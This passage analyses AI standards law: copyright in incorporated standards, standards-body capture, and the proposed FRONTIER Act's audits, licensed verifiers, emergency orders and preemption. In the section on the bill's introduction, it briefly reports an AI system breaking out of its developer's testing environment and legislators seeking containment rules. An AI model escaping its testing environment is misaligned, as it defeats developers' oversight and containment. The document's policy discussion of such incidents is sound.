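Federal employees' official work has no copyright in the United States, so anyone can copy NIST's AI RMF. Private bodies hold the copyright in standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and sell copies to help fund their work. If a law relies on one of these standards, people may have to pay to find out what the law requires.

The main case began in 2013, when three standards organisations sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts legal documents online for free. One of them was ASTM, which publishes standards for materials and products. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* that the nonprofit could post standards that governments had incorporated into law. The court treated this as fair use, an exception to copyright, because the nonprofit made no money from the copies, the public needed the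 full text to know the law, and the publishers had little solid evidence of lost sales.

The court didn't hold that a standard loses its copyright when a government incorporates it into law. It also didn't order publishers to provide free copies, so people still depend on groups like Public.Resource.Org to post them. The ruling helps less with newer editions that no law has adopted.

In an earlier 2018 ruling in the same case, the court indicated that copying a standard is easier to justify when its text is essential to understanding a legal duty. ISO/IEC 42001 would fit that description if a law made it compulsory. It is less clear whether the ruling would cover a standard that companies only have to consider, or can use as a defence.

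Courts elsewhere have mostly favoured public access to such standards. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled in 2024 for a publisher that had copied Canadian model codes adopted as law in Canada. That October, a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes, a commercial website, to take down ASTM standards used in building codes, and ASTM appealed. The EU's Court of Justice also ordered access to harmonised standards in 2024, on different legal grounds.

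Standards bodies want Congress to pass the Pro Codes Act, which would let a publisher keep its copyright in a standard adopted as law if it made the text free to read online. The bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in a House vote in July 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Free online access would help someone check a single clause, but a publisher could still stop a researcher from downloading and comparing several standards.

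A legislature can avoid the dispute by citing only free documents. In AI law, those are mostly NIST's, which have fewer firm requirements than ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature could also pay the publisher to provide a free public copy, or make one a condition of using the standard. If the publisher refused, the state would have to do without the standard.

### Who decides what counts as best practice

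Companies have good reason to influence a standard that has legal force. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, a type of tubing that protects electrical wires. Steel conduit manufacturers had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued under competition law, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable.

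People can also change a standard's effect by influencing how it is interpreted. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers with ties to one manufacturer helped produce an official-looking letter that cast doubt on the safety of a competitor's boiler part. The Supreme Court held the engineering society liable. A statute that specifies which edition of a standard applies wouldn't prevent this kind of abuse, because the abuse doesn't require changing the standard's text.

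Defenders of standards bodies reply that open consensus procedures limit the power of any one interest. The AI RMF partly supports their argument. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed to the first version. NIST published the comments it received, so outsiders can check who asked for a change. NIST staff wrote the final text, so a company couldn't control it by recruiting extra voters.

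But open procedures don't fully solve the problem, since the steel companies followed the association's rules when they packed its meeting. Participation also takes time and money. A large developer can assign several engineers to a committee for years, while a small charity may struggle to send one person to a few meetings. Frontier AI developers also know far more than anyone else about their own models.

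NIST is trying to widen participation with "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public input and then offers to private standards bodies. It has released two outlines, one on testing AI systems and the other on documenting datasets and models. This gives people outside the standards bodies' committees a say while the text is still easy to change, although the committees can rewrite it afterwards.

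Industry can also influence which subjects get a standard. NIST reported in March that CAISI planned guidelines on preventing "distillation", in which a competitor trains its model on another model's answers. This work has a national security rationale, but it also protects developers' commercial interests. Meanwhile, AI 800-1, which asks developers to take costly precautions against misuse, has not moved past its second draft. This doesn't prove that companies set the priorities, since the White House also wants to protect American models from foreign competitors.

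A standard can also let developers decide how their systems are tested. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards work in the United States, describes a NIST draft of this kind in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The draft, AI 200-2, helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". Custom tests are often better for managing a particular system, but a legislature that cited this document would be letting each developer design the tests it has to pass.

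The consensus argument is weakest for the vaguest references, such as "industry best practices". NIST and ISO have procedures for hearing objections, but a habit can become a "best practice" without any such procedure. Citing a named document therefore limits industry influence better, though it gives more power to whoever controls that document.

Legislators can also require an official to review cited standards every year or two, consult independent experts, and publish reasons for keeping or replacing the standards. California already requires a yearly review of SB 53's definitions. An official reviewing standards could reject one that mainly protected the companies that wrote it. However, many people qualified to judge frontier safety tests work or have worked for the developers, and reviewers without that experience may rely on what the companies tell them.

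## Bills in Congress on binding federal standards

Congress could settle many of the arguments about "best practices" by ordering a federal official to write binding safety rules for frontier developers. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The six sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats, including Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who helped write the bill.

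The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, borrows heavily from California's SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and a similar definition of catastrophic risk, and it requires developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Unlike SB 53, it lets a federal official set the minimum requirements for what a framework must contain.

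### Three sizes of developer

A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development, both counted over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an auditor every year |
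| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

Counting spending closes a gap in SB 53, which measures size by revenue alone. A start-up with $2 billion in AI spending and $100 million in sales would have to publish a framework under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. A company with almost no sales would still be exempt from this duty, however much it spent. The Commerce Department would also have to publish its register, so outsiders could see which large developers the law covers.

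The official in charge can raise the thresholds but can't lower them. This is a serious flaw in the computing power threshold, because Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models that need less computing power.

### How guidance could become a rule

NIST's draft on misuse, AI 800-1, advises developers to compare their red team's expertise, time and resources with those of a realistic attacker. Nobody has to follow this advice now. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could become binding on a large developer in these steps:

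1. **Disclosure.** The developer's framework has to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". If NIST's advice is widely accepted, the developer has to deal with it.
2. **Rulemaking.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security has 180 days after enactment to issue regulations with minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary has to publish a proposal and consider public comments, and could then copy NIST's advice into the rule or incorporate it by reference.
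3. **Commitment.** The developer writes the comparison into its framework, and the Act requires it to comply with its framework.
4. **Audit.** Every year, an independent auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied".
5. **Penalty.** The US attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. A developer that left the comparison undone for 30 days could owe $30 million. State attorneys general who opt in to the federal reporting system can sue too.

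The first step is already a little stricter than California's SB 53, on which it is modeled. SB 53 requires developers to explain only how they "approach" incorporating outside standards, while the FRONTIER Act requires them to explain how they incorporate them, which suggests that they have to incorporate something. But the bill doesn't name any documents or define "widely-accepted", so this step alone would leave developers and courts with much the same problem as the phrase "industry-consensus best practices".

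The second step could solve the problem, depending on what the Under Secretary writes. The regulations have to "address" every subject that a framework covers. A rule giving outside testers at least six weeks would meet this requirement, but so would a rule requiring developers to describe their testing, which adds nothing to the statute. The six-month deadline is also very short, a third of the time NIST took to write the AI RMF, so the Under Secretary would probably start with general rules and improve them in the yearly reviews that the bill requires.

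The bill also has a gap in enforcement. Its penalties apply to violations of the section on transparency, but the power to set minimum requirements is in a different section, and the bill doesn't state that a framework has to meet the regulations. A court would probably read the two sections together, since the regulations would otherwise have no purpose. A developer facing a $30 million fine would still have good reason to argue otherwise, and Congress could prevent the dispute by adding one sentence that requires frameworks to meet the regulations.

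If the Under Secretary missed the deadline, large developers would still have to publish frameworks a year after enactment. Until the regulations came out, the federal law would work much like SB 53, but with an auditor.

### Independent verification organisations

The yearly audit checks whether a large developer keeps its promises. For very large developers, the bill adds a check on whether those promises are good enough. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, would examine the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards, both for models it releases and for those it uses only internally.

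To get a licence, an IVO submits a plan that sets out its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary can approve the plan only after finding every part adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry. These plans would therefore contain much of the real technical standard. One IVO might adopt NIST's methods for measuring uplift while another used its own, and both could hold licences.

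The IVO must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain in writing how it has responded, or intends to respond, to any recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to say whether it considers the response adequate. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment.

The bill does not explicitly require developers to make the corrections. Suppose an IVO tells a developer to double the length of its tests of whether a model helps with nerve agents, and the developer answers that it will extend them by one day. The IVO can call this inadequate, and the Under Secretary will know about it. But the listed violations concern failures to hire the IVO, give it access, respond to it or tell the truth, and the developer has committed none of them. The bill tells the Under Secretary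 to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap. It would be safer for Congress to let the Under Secretary order a correction directly.

Developers would choose and pay their own IVOs, so they would have an incentive to look for a lenient one. The bill tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest and the threat of revoking an IVO's licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The exception is when the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice, which gives the IVO a strong reason to report its doubts.

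Private lawsuits would add almost no pressure, because a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. It couldn't be guilty of wilful misconduct if it had acted consistently with the law and the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations, so following voluntary federal guidance would help protect it from liability. The best argument for the immunity is that nobody would insure a small firm against a disaster with thousands of victims. A cap on damages would have solved that problem while keeping careless assessors liable for some of the harm.

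### Acceptable risk

IVOs would judge developers against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill's definition, a developer meets this test if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. NIST lets developers set their own risk tolerance, so even a general federal test would be a large change.

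The test is easier to pass than it sounds. A model that will probably bring society $50 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected harm is $10 billion. If ten developers each released such a model, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%.

Now suppose a $1 million safeguard would halve the risk, preventing $5 billion in expected harm. The developer would pass without it, because the benefits already outweigh the harm. Negligence law is stricter. Judge Learned Hand, who decided the tugboat case, later proposed a formula that requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. By that formula, leaving out the safeguard would be extremely careless. The bill could likewise require developers to take every precaution whose benefit clearly exceeds its cost.

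The figures in this example are also much more certain than any an IVO would have. No one can measure a 1% chance of an event that has never happened, and the company that wants to sell a model has the most information about its benefits.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No American AI institute has had a similar power.

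The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, if possible after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30. A final order would need written reasons and would last 90 days, renewable on new findings. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

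Published guidance would bind the government here. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to apply any methods the Secretary has published that are relevant to the danger, and include the results in an assessment. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so a finished version of its draft on measuring uplift might count. A developer could then challenge an order in court if officials had ignored the department's own method. Provisional orders wouldn't need such an assessment, and except on constitutional grounds, courts couldn't review them until a final order followed.

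The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had the bill been law, Anthropic could have challenged the Commerce Department's export-control letter of June 2026 by arguing that the department had used the wrong procedure. The department could have replied that it acted for general national security reasons, not because of an imminent catastrophe, so the bill would limit such letters without ruling them out.

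### Changes since the June draft

Seven weeks before introducing the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It also covered education, the labour market, cybersecurity and research. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison with state laws, identifies the rules on frontier models as the most important part for many companies.

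| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Federal body | CAISI, which the draft would have written into statute | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| "Large" developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, as in California | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | One review of both compliance and adequacy, by a licensed IVO | A yearly audit of compliance, and a separate assessment of adequacy for very large developers |
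| Failure of a safeguard | A critical safety incident in itself | An incident only if it leads to a listed event, such as loss of control |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Limits on state law | Three years | No end date |

Under the June draft, CAISI would have written voluntary standards and analysed the IVOs' reports. This would have put the people who test models close to those who check developers, but it might have made developers less open with CAISI. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI. H.R. 9363, a separate bill on CAISI, would keep it voluntary.

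The advocacy group ARI called the July bill an improvement but objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. That objection is mostly right, though the bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident. An employee who learned that the company had published false test results would have no such channel, and the bill wouldn't stop the company from firing that person.

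Public Knowledge, a consumer group, criticised the June draft but now supports the FRONTIER Act. Trahan said the sponsors had worked with the group to address its concerns, according to a release copied by Capitol Releases.

The week the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, pointed to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill treats losing control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report the attack on Hugging Face, even though the attack fell below SB 53's threshold. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam,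 wanted in August to add language on containing AI systems.

### What would happen to state laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the most disputed part of the bill. States could no longer "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

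Because of the word "new," a state could argue that its existing law imposes no new obligations and so survives. But a court would more likely side with the developers, because the ban on enforcing laws makes more sense if it covers existing ones and the sponsors want a single national standard.

States would keep their general laws, including those on negligence and consumer protection. California's suit against OpenAI could therefore continue. States could also still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

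The bill may also leave states a power that its sponsors didn't intend. Suppose California required two people to approve every access to unreleased model weights. Such a rule isn't about disclosure, auditing or reporting, so the ban doesn't clearly cover it. Read literally, the bill would let California set a binding security standard but forbid it from making developers report on their compliance or hire an auditor to check it. Developers would argue that the state rule conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and it's hard to predict whether they would win.

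Timing is a bigger problem. The bill sets no start date for preemption, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the Act. If that happened on 1 March 2027, the main federal deadlines would be:

- **28 August 2027:** regulations on frameworks and on licensing IVOs.
- **1 March 2028:** the first frameworks and compliance audits.
- **One year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its licence:** assessments of very large developers.

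Developers would have to publish reports on new models from the start. But if preemption covers existing laws, there would be a year in which no state could enforce a duty to publish and follow a framework, before a federal duty replaced it. The last deadline might never arrive, because it depends on the Under Secretary granting a licence. Congress could avoid gaps by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

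### Other ways to divide the work

Other bills would have different bodies write the standards. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. The department would design the tests, and a developer that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The department's national laboratories already employ experts on nuclear weapons, so it could test for some dangers better than a new office. But the bill does not set a level of danger at which a system fails.

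An earlier House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023, would have required the Federal Trade Commission to write disclosure standards in consultation with NIST and enforce them. NIST has a similar role in cybersecurity. The bill covered what developers must tell the public and wouldn't have set a minimum level of safety.

Bills on binding federal standards are a small part of the AI legislation in Congress. Members have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

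### Should government set the standards?

Supporters of government standards start from the premise that a company shouldn't write the rules by which the law judges it. ARI and California's November recommendations both call for public bodies to set those rules. The evidence for this premise is good, and includes OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over an ambiguous framework and the defence contractors' unreliable scores.

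Whether a government office would write better rules depends on its staff, money and independence. CAISI, the obvious source of expertise, is weak on all three. The FRONTIER Act authorises no money for the Under Secretary's work, apart from fees to cover the cost of the register. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't require Senate confirmation or fix a term of office. An administration that disliked the law could appoint someone who would write the weakest rules the text allowed. Supporters of government standards should therefore care about the office's budget and independence as much as its powers.

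Opponents' best argument is that nobody yet knows how to measure many of the dangers, so early rules may write bad tests into law. This is persuasive against a numerical pass mark for, say, help with biological weapons, but much weaker against minimum requirements for effort, such as the time and access that outside testers get. The FRONTIER Act also allows for change through yearly reviews, and an IVO can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete. Those reviews may still be slow, because every change to the regulations has to go through public comment.

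The other objection is to a "patchwork" of state laws. In November 2025 President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in WLF 2026, a Washington Legal Foundation commentary on the June draft). Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also warns of a "fifty-state patchwork".

The patchwork of state laws is so far quite small for frontier developers. Only three states have comprehensive frontier AI laws, and these are similar. They differ on details such as the deadline for reporting an incident, but a developer can usually meet the stricter deadline everywhere. Complying with such differences is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on AI.

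State laws on chatbots, hiring software and children's safety differ much more and affect many smaller companies, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place. The patchwork argument therefore gives only limited support to the preemption in the bill. The argument would be stronger if states began to impose conflicting duties, for example if one state required developers to give its officials model weights that another required them to keep strictly confidential.

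A reasonable compromise would be a federal minimum that every developer must meet, with states free to add stricter rules that don't conflict with it. This would give up some of the uniformity that many companies want most from a federal law. Some opponents want no preemption at all. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, strongly opposed the June draft in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

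Preemption is also the main concession that supporters of stricter rules can offer. WLF argues that displacing state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise. Developers and many Republicans want a single standard, and many Democrats will accept one only if it is strong. A federal minimum without preemption might be better policy but have little chance of becoming law.

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

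The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. In late August, Subramanyam was still pressing for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee since the start of the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The July text is weakest on making developers carry out corrections and on what happens to state laws, so the new wording will matter most there.

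Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November elections, according to News From The States' *Democrats, industry groups press for immigration changes post-midterms* (2026). Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when the new one meets on 3 January 2027 expires, and its supporters have to introduce it again. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models, and their bill expired this way within weeks.

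Democratic committee chairs will be able to decide which AI bills get a vote, but Democrats disagree on what they want. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who favoured compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. It also reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the bipartisan draft. A safety group had already complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

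Republicans will keep a lot of influence. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump, who wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, can veto a bill unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override him. If the FRONTIER Act passed in 2027, his Commerce Secretary would choose the official who writes the first regulations. Democrats who want strict standards therefore have a reason to put the most important requirements in the statute, even though an agency could update them more easily than Congress could.
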